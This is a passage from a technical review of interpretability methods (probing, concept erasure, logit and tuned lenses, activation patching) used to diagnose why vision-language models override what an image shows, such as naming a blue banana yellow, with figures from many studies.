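Another control is to give a separate classifier only the correlated variable and measure how much the hidden states add. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a classifier given only the identifier predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. A hidden-state probe with a similar score might have learned only to recognize the identifier.

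Both controls matter in *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026). A mirage is an answer a model gives as if it had seen an image when there was none. The paper examines whether models also ignore images that are present, which the output alone can't show. The researchers labelled a response mirage-like if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it said it couldn't tell.

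At first, a simple classifier that received only the words of the responses predicted these labels with 68% to 82% accuracy, better than linear probes on the hidden states. Ben-Levi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and kept pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question led to one response of each kind. The word classifier's accuracy fell to between 45% and 67%, while the linear probes scored between 57% and 75%. On one medical benchmark, the probe outperformed the word classifier by just over one percentage point. Probes on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image reached 71% to 97%, but the labels also come from comparing responses with and without the image, which may explain some of that accuracy.

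The labels have a more basic problem. A model that correctly registers a yellow banana will say "yellow", and it would probably say the same without the picture, so matching answers do not show that it ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from shortcuts in the text and others from a false image that the model constructs internally, but their evidence is correlational.

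### Does the answer depend on the information?

To test for use, researchers can remove the information and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They fitted a linear probe and deleted the part of each hidden state that it relied on. For a probe with one list of weights w, the deletion is

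h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The new state h′ has no component along w. Other directions may still contain the property, so they fitted another probe to what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label by more than a point. Deleting so many directions could damage the model regardless of what those directions encode, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions.

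| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT evidently relied on part of speech, or on something removed along with it. To check which, Elazar and colleagues restored the correct tags and retrained the output layer, and accuracy recovered to 97.3%. Removing information about where phrases start did not reduce accuracy, although a probe could read that information well. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced the model's accuracy. BERT may still have used phrase starts earlier, because removing information at one layer only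 tests whether later steps need it.

The repeated deletion is crude. For finer grammatical roles it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal was then nearly as destructive. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that makes the smallest possible change. In the version that uses the true label of each example, the calculation for a colour c comes down to

h′ = h − (μ_c − μ)

Here μ_c is the average hidden state for that colour and μ is the average over all colours. Afterwards every colour has the same average state, and no linear classifier can use the states to predict colour with a lower expected loss than it would get by ignoring them. The standard version does this without needing the colour label when the model runs.

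Even with this guarantee, a nonlinear step in the network may still recover the colour. The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee within each group of examples. The average states for blue and yellow could match over all objects and still differ among bananas.

An unchanged answer after removal can mean that the model did not use the information, or that some of it survived. It is particularly weak evidence that the model did not use the information when only the probe's own direction was removed, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. In Liao and colleagues' vertical questions, for example, the probe's direction predicted the label well, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.7%. Removing the direction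 from the average "below" state to the average "above" state lowered it to 50%.

If a model wrongly answers "yellow" about a blue object, removing the decodable information about blue can't make the answer more wrong, so researchers have to check whether the margin of "blue" over "yellow" falls instead of counting answers. Results averaged over all questions may also be a poor guide to the errors. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), interventions on directions that encode truth changed a language model's output most where it was already confident of the right answer, and had minimal effect where it favoured the wrong one.

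Probes can decode information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model trained to count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them did change it, although probes found little about the count there. Sometimes, though, higher probe accuracy does accompany greater use. *Cosine Misleads* compares differently trained versions of a vision-language model that computes extra internal vectors before answering. The versions in which a probe could decode more about the answer from later states also depended more on those vectors, with a correlation of magnitude 0.92. Whether probe accuracy tracks use needs to be tested in each model.

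### Probes for the fact and probes for the mistake

So far the probe's label has been a fact about the picture, such as the colour of the banana. Many studies instead train a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Success is often reported as evidence that the model "knows" it is wrong, but it doesn't show that the model's activations encode the right answer. The probe could predict an error because the object is small or of a kind the model often gets wrong, even if the activations contain no trace of the right colour.

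*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". Its hidden-state probe for correctness was only 2.4 points better than the best predictor built from question features over all items, and 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. Hidden states should be more informative about refusal than about correctness, because the network itself computes the decision to refuse.

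A model's hidden states may also predict whether its answers are correct no better than another model's hidden states do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict a language model's correctness from its own representation of the question and from other models' representations. Both kinds of probe did about equally well on standard tests. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the probes may detect how hard a question is for models in general.

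Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, separate general difficulty from self-knowledge in vision-language models. Their evidence comes from the models' text output and answer probabilities, not classifiers on hidden states, despite the word "probing" in the subtitle. They asked 27 open and 6 commercial models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task. The open models' predictions correctly identified the harder of two kinds 52% of the time, compared with 94% when using the average accuracy of the other models.

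They then removed the part of each model's accuracy and predictions that the other models' average could explain, and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.12, with an interval that included zero, so the models' predictions revealed little about their particular weaknesses. The average probability that a model assigned to its own answers on five questions of the same kind had a higher correlation, 0.26. This probability provides real but modest information about where a model will fail, but does not provide the right answers.

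Correctness probes may be weakest on overrides. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. False answers that drew on learned associations produced internal states much like those of true answers, and standard detectors failed on them. Answering "yellow" for a blue banana also draws on a well-learned association, so a correctness probe might well rate that answer as reliable.

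### Do hidden states know more than the output?

Researchers have debated for years whether a text model's hidden states contain correct answers that its output lacks. Collin Burns and colleagues argued early on that they do, using a method that needs no labels. The method looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives consistent values to a statement and its negation, so that if one is probably true, the other is probably false. Truth has this property, but so does any other feature that reverses when a statement is negated.

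Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that classifiers detected errors better when given the hidden states at the exact words of the answer. The classifiers carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a single, universal signal of truth. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models on hidden states, fitted with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This is good evidence that the states contain useful information, but as with the dog breeds, the linear model may have learned something from the labels that the language model could not have stated.

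Whether decodable information appears to go unused depends heavily on how researchers measure what the output reflects. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among candidate answers. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this method scored 80% on a science test, compared with 48% when they chose the answer whose wording had the highest probability under the model. But a model can assign a low probability to a correct answer because it is more likely to generate a different wording.

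The largest gains, 38 to 52 points, came on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the most probable wording is often wrong. The direction did not help with answers that models wrote themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. They attribute this result to the difference in format. Question format could also affect the output. If the model is given lettered options and only has to pick a letter, its preferred phrasing no longer counts against the right answer, so some of the apparent hidden knowledge may be available from the output.

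*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found a measurement error in a software library that estimates a model's confidence. The library read the probability of "True" at a position where the model was about to write something else. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.42 on one test and 0.19 on another, both worse than guessing. Almost any probe would look good compared with those scores. When the output is measured better, a probe's advantage can be small. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding hidden states to the information in the output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

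The text results don't settle the question for images, because a picture can contradict what the model learned in training. But they do set a standard for studies of vision-language models. Before concluding that a model knows something it doesn't report, researchers should ask for the answer in the format the model handles best, and check the logits of "blue" and "yellow" as well as the word it writes.

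## Does the correct answer form inside the network and then lose?

A language model builds its answer over dozens of layers, so "blue" could be the leading answer at layer 20 and "yellow" at the last layer. Observing this switch would give more direct evidence of an override than a trained probe can. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, uses the model's own output layer, so it needs no labels.

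### Reading an answer before the last layer

Each layer of a language model adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so the states at different depths keep roughly the same format. Normally the model applies its output layer only to the last of them. The logit lens applies it to the earlier ones as well. For a word t at layer ℓ, the calculation is

logit_ℓ(t) = LN(h_ℓ) · W[t]

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at the answer position after layer ℓ. LN is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the numbers in that state, and W[t] is the list of output weights for the word t. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as approximating what the model would output if it had to answer at that layer.

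Doing this for both colours gives the margin of "blue" over "yellow" at every layer. Researchers usually plot the two logits against depth, and the curves cross where the higher-scoring colour changes.

Halfway through the network, this readout already helps predict the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell took it at layer 20 of three LLaVA models and used it to predict whether each model would follow the image on the implausible scenes of WHOOPS-AHA. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.83, and it was lower for models whose curves cross later.

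An answer's measured rank can depend on which word forms are tracked. "Blue", "blue" and "blue" with a space in front are separate tokens with separate logits. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues track up to six forms of each colour, including capitals and fragments of hexadecimal colour codes, and take the highest logit at each layer. In BLIP-2, an older model, this moved the image's answer from rank 170 in the vocabulary to an average rank of 2.8. Tracking only one form would have made the right colour seem an unlikely answer. Taking the maximum has a smaller drawback, since a word with more forms has more chances of a high score.

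### Three shapes the curves can take

"Blue" may never rise at all. This would happen if the model failed to perceive the blue, but also if the image tokens encoded it and attention never carried it to the answer position. Applying the lens to the image tokens too can help distinguish these cases. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) does this for pictures of text, in the same run that produces the wrong answer. To see when a patch's states start to encode the words drawn in it, the paper records when those words enter the lens's top five and compares them with words from elsewhere in the image.

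"Blue" may also rise, lead for a while and then fall behind. One would want to see this curve before saying that the model had the answer and lost it. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its picture has a short slanted line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. People tend to choose a lower dot, on average the 4.65th from the top, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average choice was the 5.22nd.

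The researchers had the model continue the phrase "The line would hit the" and measured the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 at each of its 64 layers. Between layers 35 and 45, the correct digit, "1", was briefly the most probable of the nine, peaking at about 0.4 to 0.5. At the last layer, its probability was 0.04, and "5" was the most probable at 0.29.

That looks like an override, but one picture isn't enough to establish that. The middle layers may favour "1" for reasons unrelated to the line. It rose in the same way after "The topmost dot is the", which the model can complete without using the line. It did not take over after "The number five is the", so it isn't a fixed default, but it could still be a common first guess for questions about position. It is also the first digit of "10" and "11", which are possible answers. A line pointing at the seventh dot would be a better test,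 because "7" should then lead in the middle layers. Watanabe and colleagues recommend pictures where the correct dot is in the middle of the column.

In the remaining case, "blue" ranks below the competing answer at every layer, although a probe can decode it. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report something similar for missing parts. They removed one essential part, such as a kettle's spout, from the object in each of 452 photographs and asked whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "not visible" for only 29.4% of the edited pictures. A linear probe at the answer position separated edited from original pictures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer on. Using the logit lens to read the digit for "not visible" gave an AUROC of at most 0.64 in the first 32 layers and at most 0.75 in the last four.

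The probe may be detecting traces of image editing, because an image generator made most of the edits by re-rendering the picture. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the network registered the missing spout and failed to say so. When Luo and colleagues probed the image tokens, a region far from the missing part worked as well as the part's own region (0.734 against 0.727). The lens was also at a disadvantage because it had to find a "2", the label for "not visible" in this question, and a middle layer could encode that the spout is missing without yet linking that to the label.

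### Early layers and other lenses

The output layer was trained to turn only final hidden states into words. As *PatchLens* warns, applying it to early layers often gives apparently unrelated words, and information that the model uses later may never appear among the top-ranked words. A lead for "yellow" at layer 5 therefore means little, and a low curve for "blue" doesn't prove that information about blue is absent.

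Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with this. It adds a trained correction for each layer:

logit_ℓ(t) = LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W[t]

The matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ are trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output, then fixed. The early layers then give more sensible words. But because the tuned lens is itself a trained readout, it could mislead us about whether "blue" ranked above "yellow" in earlier layers. If a model nearly always ends on "yellow" for bananas, the correction could learn to output "yellow" as soon as the hidden state indicates a banana, even if the model itself determines the colour much later.

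The choice of lens can also shift the apparent timing by many layers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes another successor, the J-lens, which maps intermediate states into the final layer's format before applying the output layer. *MicroLens* (2026) compared it with the logit lens on two-step questions, such as one about Dallas that requires first identifying Texas. The J-lens could read the intermediate idea at layer 7, but the logit lens could read it only at layer 22. So if "blue" seems to rise late, the delay may come from the lens.

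### Was the blue weaker in the failures?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made the most extensive use of the logit lens on this problem, running ten open models on 493 recoloured objects and 727 pictures with reversed sizes, all from Visual CounterFact. For each item, they looked for the crossover, the first layer at which the answer shown in the image overtakes the expected one and still leads at the next layer. For colour, the average crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

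So "yellow" usually leads first and "blue" overtakes it, which is the reverse of the correct answer forming and then losing. The average curves combine successes and failures, so they don't show whether "blue" ever led in the runs that ended on "yellow".

The size results are less reliable. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, agreement with the original results was only 48% to 54%, which suggests that the models were partly matching keywords. The rest of the analysis mostly concerns colour.

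To test whether the failures lacked visual information, they ran each model on the recoloured picture and on the ordinary one, and measured the distance between the two hidden states at three quarters of the crossover depth:

d = ‖h(altered) − h(ordinary)‖

The distance measures how much recolouring the object changed the state. An item is a success if the image's answer has the higher logit at the last layer. If the failures were errors of perception, the distance should be smaller for failures than for successes. These are the results for six of the ten models.

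| Model | Successes, of 493 | Distance, successes | Distance, failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 460 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 1.20 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 356 | 31.0 | 30.5 | 1.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 471 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| InternVL2 8B | 281 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 454 | 145.6 | 151.9 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 437 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 0.81 |

Across all ten models, the ratios ranged from 0.81 to 1.20. The distance was significantly smaller for failures in only one model, LLaVA-v1.5 7B, and significantly larger in three. In 3,451 runs of the seven smaller models, the distance predicted success with an AUROC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. Across those seven models, the final margin correlated much more strongly with the success rate (0.847) than the distance did (0.198). Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models register the blue equally well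 in both groups, and that the failures come from arbitration.

The correlation of 0.847 adds little to that argument. A run counts as a success exactly when its final margin is positive, so models with larger margins tend to have more successes, whatever causes the failures. The correlation is also based on only seven models.

The distances are better evidence, but they are not specific to colour. Two states may be far apart because one picture shows a typical banana and the other an odd fruit, even if the network has not identified the odd fruit as blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the distance measures overall divergence. They also trained linear probes. A tenth of the way through the network, the probes already had an AUC of at least 0.865, and their average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between successes and failures.

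Those probes may not have been specific to colour either. The paper's limitations section recommends probes "trained on specific attribute labels" as a more targeted test, so the existing ones apparently separated altered pictures from ordinary ones. As with the missing parts, a probe could tell them apart from traces of the edit. For InternVL2, the AUC was already 1.000 a tenth of the way through the network, as might be expected if the two sets of pictures differed in some simple way.

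The InternVL2 results also give reason to doubt the grouping. The model succeeded on 281 of the 493 items (57%) when judged by its logits, but its accuracy before steering was 83.6% on 293 of these items in the same paper's steering experiment. Many runs in its failure group probably produced correct answers, so comparing the two groups is weak evidence of how its errors arise.

In most of the ten models, recolouring an object changed the hidden states about as much in failures as in successes, which suggests that the encoder doesn't simply miss the change. But this doesn't show that the states represented "blue" and that "yellow" then overrode it.

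### Patching and steering the ten models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used activation patching to test for causes. For 100 colour items in each of nine models, they chose one layer from the crossover analysis and replaced its hidden states at every position with those from a run on the ordinary picture. This changed the answer from the image's colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of the runs. Patching only the image tokens produced most of this effect in the smaller models and all of it in the three largest. Patching only the text positions changed at most 2% of the answers.

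Replacing all the image-token states is much like swapping the photograph. From that layer on, the network works with the states of a yellow banana, and it answers "yellow". This is good evidence that the models' right answers depend on the image tokens. But every one of these flips turned a right answer into a wrong one, so they are not evidence about the runs that were wrong to begin with. The researchers also stress that no answer changed from the usual colour to the image's. This was expected, because a donor run on a yellow banana contains no information about blue. A drop in the margin of the failed runs would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the blue in the image had some influence even though the model answered "yellow".

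Replacing the state at the answer position alone flipped 0% to 1% of the answers. This is a reason for caution about the crossover, because the lens reads that same position. The state there evidently doesn't determine the answer yet, since later layers can still draw on the image tokens.

Finally, they tried to correct the errors by steering three of the models. From 200 training items they computed the average hidden state for altered pictures and subtracted the average for ordinary ones. They then added a multiple α of this difference at every token position:

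h′ = h + α (mean h(altered) − mean h(ordinary))

In a more selective version, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They raised the 50 features most typical of altered pictures and lowered the 50 most typical of ordinary pictures.

At each model's best layer, accuracy on the 293 held-out items rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points, a net gain of 4 to 11 items, compared with 34 to 48 wrong answers per model. The researchers tried five layers and several strengths, so some of the gain may come from picking the best result.

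The cause of the gain is also unclear. The altered objects have many different colours, so averaging over them should cancel most of what is specific to any one colour, such as blue. The remainder may be something that altered pictures have in common. Steering worked best in early layers, and at InternVL2's crossover it added at most 0.3 points. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that steering must come before the arbitration starts. The result would fit equally well if the visual signal were too weak in early layers and the added vector strengthened it.

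### A count that surfaces midway

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* offers more direct evidence from the failed runs themselves. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B or its 7-billion-parameter version gave the familiar count, the true count was often decodable at a middle layer. In these cases, a nonlinear probe at the answer position gave the true count a probability above 50%, at a layer where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. The familiar count then overtook it and stayed ahead through the remaining layers.

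This is the rise and fall that an override should produce, although it comes from trained probes, not the logit lens. The probes' training also answers one of the objections to the ten-model study. The researchers trained them only on ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly (19,753 for the smaller model), so the probes could not have learned traces of editing from altered pictures. The result may still be due to chance, because the true count needed to lead at only one of the reliable layers. It would help to know how often the same probe gives the altered count more than 50% on the ordinary picture.

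The researchers next compared matched pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. There were 197 such pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right about 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the altered ones. For each pair they measured how much the edit moved the probe's margin s, the logit of the altered count minus that of the familiar one, and how much it moved the model's output margin t:

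u = s(altered) − s(ordinary)

M = t(altered) − t(ordinary)

If the model uses what the probe detects, pairs with a large u should also have a large M. This relationship was weak in the middle third of the layers, where an increase of one standard deviation in u went with an increase of 0.12 logits in M. In the last third, the increase was 0.88 logits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B also had a strong relationship only in the later layers. A strong relationship is unsurprising near the end, because those states are about to become the output. The weak relationship in the middle layers matters more, because the true count was often decodable there.

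A patching experiment on the smaller model tested the direction that the ten-model study left out. The researchers copied the answer-position state from the altered picture's run into the ordinary picture's run, one layer at a time. Patching had little effect through the middle layers. The average shift towards the altered count rose from 0.067 logits just before layer 27 to 0.223 just after it, and nearly all of that increase came from the layer's attention step. At the last layer the shift was 0.301.

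Replacing the answer-position state after the last layer reproduces the output of the altered picture's run. So the extra leg changed the model's output by only 0.301 logits on average, which multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35. The experiment traces how this very small visual effect reaches the answer position, but it doesn't identify what kept the effect so small.

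The lack of effect in the middle layers may mean that the network doesn't use the count that the probe finds there. Or the network may use the count, but the later layers of the patched run also draw on the ordinary picture's image tokens, which contain no extra leg and could cancel the transplanted state. Patching only the answer position in the ten-model study had the same problem.

Training also hints that the weakness lies in the later layers. Fine-tuning the language model on altered pictures from the benchmark raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the trained middle layers into the original model brought accuracy to 24.3%, and copying the last 14 to 20 layers brought the largest improvement. But the training pictures came from the same matched pairs, so the later layers may partly have learned particular answers.

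### Redrawing the picture from the last layer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested what the image tokens still contain at the last layer by trying to redraw the picture from them. They left three small models unchanged and trained an image generator, using only real photographs, to reconstruct the photographs from each model's last-layer image tokens. They then ran the models on VLMBias images of animals with an abnormal number of legs, where all three score near zero. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructions and found the abnormal number in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. For objects in unusual colours, the reconstructions were right 94% to 98% of the time.

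This is strong evidence that the visual information was present even when the models answered incorrectly. A generator trained on real animals should, if anything, draw the usual number of legs. Because the models were wrong about nearly every picture, most of the successful reconstructions must be of pictures they got wrong. By the definitions used here, most of these errors are reporting errors.

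The result is weaker evidence about whether the right answer ever formed, because people did the counting, and image tokens can preserve the outlines of five legs without containing the number five. Both studies included Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The extra leg was recoverable from the image tokens for 93.4% of the animals, while the true count was decodable at the answer position in 49.8% of the errors. The test items and methods differ, but the gap suggests that in many failures the network preserved the legs but never produced the correct count before answering "four".

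Li and colleagues studied what makes a model switch between competing answers, though they did not follow those answers from layer to layer. They gave models the same picture and question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it, and scored the pair as correct if the model favoured the right answer under each instruction. Six models got an average of 14.7% of pairs correct, and fine-tuning raised this to 52.7%. Patching between the two kinds of run then located the switch in a fairly narrow band of layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the band in one direction was layers 13 to 18 of 32.

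The researchers also learned a single direction that controls the switch. Setting the original models' states along it, without any instruction, brought the score to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The learned direction can therefore push the original models towards the image or towards the expectation. But the patching doesn't show where the original models' errors arose, because it used only fine-tuned models. The original ones followed both instructions too rarely.

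Their comparison of pictures with sentences bears more directly on those errors. The models sometimes received a statement such as "The horse has 5 legs" in place of the picture. When told to go by the evidence, the original models did so 73.9% of the time for sentences and 45.7% for pictures. When told to ignore it, they did so at almost equal rates, 69.5% for sentences and 68.9% for pictures. If the expectation of four legs overrode the picture only because it was so strong, it should have overridden the sentence about as often.

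A sentence states the answer, but the model has to work out a count from a picture. The scores suggest that this difference matters a great deal. For counts, the models got both instructions right for 60.4% of the sentences and 2.8% of the pictures. For colours, which need no working out, the figures were closer, at 49.1% and 32.8%.

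## What can activation patching prove about where an error arises?

Probes and the logit lens only read a network's states. Activation patching replaces some of them and measures how the output changes, so it can show that a state affects the answer. Suppose a model outputs "yellow" for a picture of a blue banana, and replacing states at one layer changes the output to "blue". This usually doesn't prove that the error arose at that layer.

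### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on an input that it answers correctly, and save its internal states. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a changed input that no longer leads to that answer. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's state with the one saved from the clean run. This is the patched run.
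4. Repeat step 3 for each component of interest.

A component can be the whole hidden state at one position and layer, or only the output of one attention or feed-forward step. In each run the researchers measure the margin m, here of "blue" over "yellow", and then calculate

total effect = m(clean) − m(corrupted)

indirect effect = m(patched) − m(corrupted)

share recovered = indirect effect / total effect

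Suppose the margin is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The total effect is 4 and the indirect effect is 3, so the patch recovers three quarters of the difference. It also changes the answer, because the margin goes from negative to positive.

The shares of different components can add up to more than 1, since several components may carry the same information. A share means little when the clean and corrupted margins are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

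### Restoring a failed run and breaking a successful one

The procedure above restores an answer. Researchers can also do the reverse, copying a state from the corrupted run into the clean one to see whether the model loses the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring the answer tests whether a state is enough to bring it back, while disrupting the answer tests whether the state is necessary.

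The two tests can give different results. Suppose information about blue can reach the answer position either directly from the image tokens or through the words of the question, and one route is enough. Restoring either route repairs the answer, but breaking only one does nothing. Suppose instead that the model needs both the colour and the location of the object. Breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. A researcher who only breaks things could miss both routes in the first case, and one who only restores them could miss both pieces of information in the second.

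Some components become active only when others fail. In GPT-2, an early language model, disabling an attention head that copies a name into the answer causes a backup head to do some of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a component that normally adds 2 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.6.

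*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that a successful patch shows that changing the patched component is sufficient to change the output on average. It doesn't show that this is the only component that could do so, or that a particular answer depended on it. Patching in both directions gives stronger evidence for these claims but doesn't prove them.

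### Choices that change the result

Patching can only trace what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a sentence about the country Angela Merkel leads with the same sentence about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that deal with the person, but not those that register that the answer should be a country, because that is the same in both sentences. The choice of donor run likewise limits what patching can find in the blue banana case.

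| Donor run | What differs from the blue banana | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same banana in yellow | The object's colour | Recolouring may leave other traces |
| A grey copy | Whether the picture has colour | The shape still suggests yellow |
| An unrelated photograph | Colour, object and layout | The effect may have nothing to do with colour |
| Noise added to the image tokens | Potentially everything about the picture | The model never meets such states in normal use |

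Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the input to text models, adding noise and substituting similar words. They had GPT-2 XL complete facts about places and people, and restored the feed-forward steps of five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but there was almost no peak with similar words. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with similar words.

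A second task, in which GPT-2 small had to complete sentences with the right one of two names, suggests why. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the name gave 58% of their attention to the right one. After Zhang and Nanda added noise, those heads gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. When they then restored the heads that guide this choice, the share recovered was 1.04 if they had swapped the names and 0.49 if they had added noise. Noise had evidently disturbed more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda recommend using similar inputs instead of noise wherever possible. They tested only text models, with up to 6 billion parameters, but the same objection applies to noise in image tokens.

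The results also depend on the choice of token positions. In the name task, corrupting the repeated name missed most of the heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the two earlier names found nearly all of them. With pictures, the banana should cover the same image patches in both runs. Otherwise, activation patching may replace part of the banana with background.

Patching a band of layers can make an effect look more localised than it is. When Zhang and Nanda restored bands of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A band may matter a lot even if no single layer in it does, so they recommend starting with single layers.

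Finally, researchers have to choose whether to measure a patch's effect by changed answers, probabilities or logits. In the invented example, a patch that raised the margin from −1 to −0.1 would recover 22.5% of the difference, but counting changed answers would miss it because the answer would stay the same. Probabilities can hide negative effects because they can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run. A head that works against the right name could therefore lower its probability by at most three percentage points, and measuring probability missed one such head.

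Both papers prefer the margin, but it can mislead too. A failed run usually gives "yellow" a high logit, so a patch that only damages the network may lower that logit and raise the margin. Researchers should check that the logit for "blue" went up.

### Results that are true by construction

If researchers replace all the image tokens with the donor's at the point where they enter the language model, and the question is the same, the model must produce the donor's output because it now receives the donor's picture. (In a model with DeepStack, they must also replace the features that enter at later layers.) Replacing the answer position's state after the last layer with the donor's must also reproduce the donor's output, because the output layer reads nothing else.

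In any model of this kind, a plot of the share recovered therefore starts at 100% for the image tokens and ends at 100% for the answer position. Only the layers in between are informative, since they show where the effect moves from the image tokens to the answer position.

Replacing the states at every position of a single layer, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did on colour conflicts, has the same guaranteed result.

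In most models, the image tokens' states don't depend on the question, so swapping them between two runs on the same picture changes nothing. This also allows a simple test without patching. If the model calls a blue banana yellow but reliably answers "blue" when the question is reworded, the image tokens in both runs must contain information about the blue color.

### What would point to each kind of error?

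The best place to look for evidence is the failed run itself, here one in which the model calls the blue banana yellow.

| Test on the failed run | If it is a perception error | If it is a reporting error |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the image-token states with the yellow banana's | The logit of "blue" should not fall | The logit of "blue" falls if the information had any influence |
| Replace them with those of a clearer picture of the blue banana | The answer should become "blue" | The answer may become "blue" |
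| Ask about the same picture in other words | The answer should stay wrong | The answer may become right |

A fall in "blue" would be good evidence that the failed run had some information about the colour, especially if a donor with a green banana also raised "green". If "blue" doesn't fall, the information may have been missing, or present without affecting the output. A probe on the same states could help distinguish these two cases.

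Patching in activations from a clearer picture is a weaker test. If the patch corrects the answer, the rest of the network can evidently report blue when it receives a good enough signal. A perception error would explain this result, but the stronger signal could also have outweighed competing signals that the original signal could not.

### Why a repair doesn't locate the fault

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Suppose a researcher replaces both words with random ones and then restores only the neuron's output. The circuit produces "Prize" again, even though nothing was wrong with the neuron, because the restored output already contains the results of all the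 earlier steps.

Even if a model fails because its encoder lost the colour, copying a late answer-position state from a run that is about to output "blue" will repair the answer. The donor run could use a text-only question about the colour of a clear sky, because at the last layer the patch copies the donor's answer.

A successful patch therefore shows where an intervention can correct the error. To find where the error arose, researchers also need to know what the failed run's states contained before the patched point.

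### States the network would never produce

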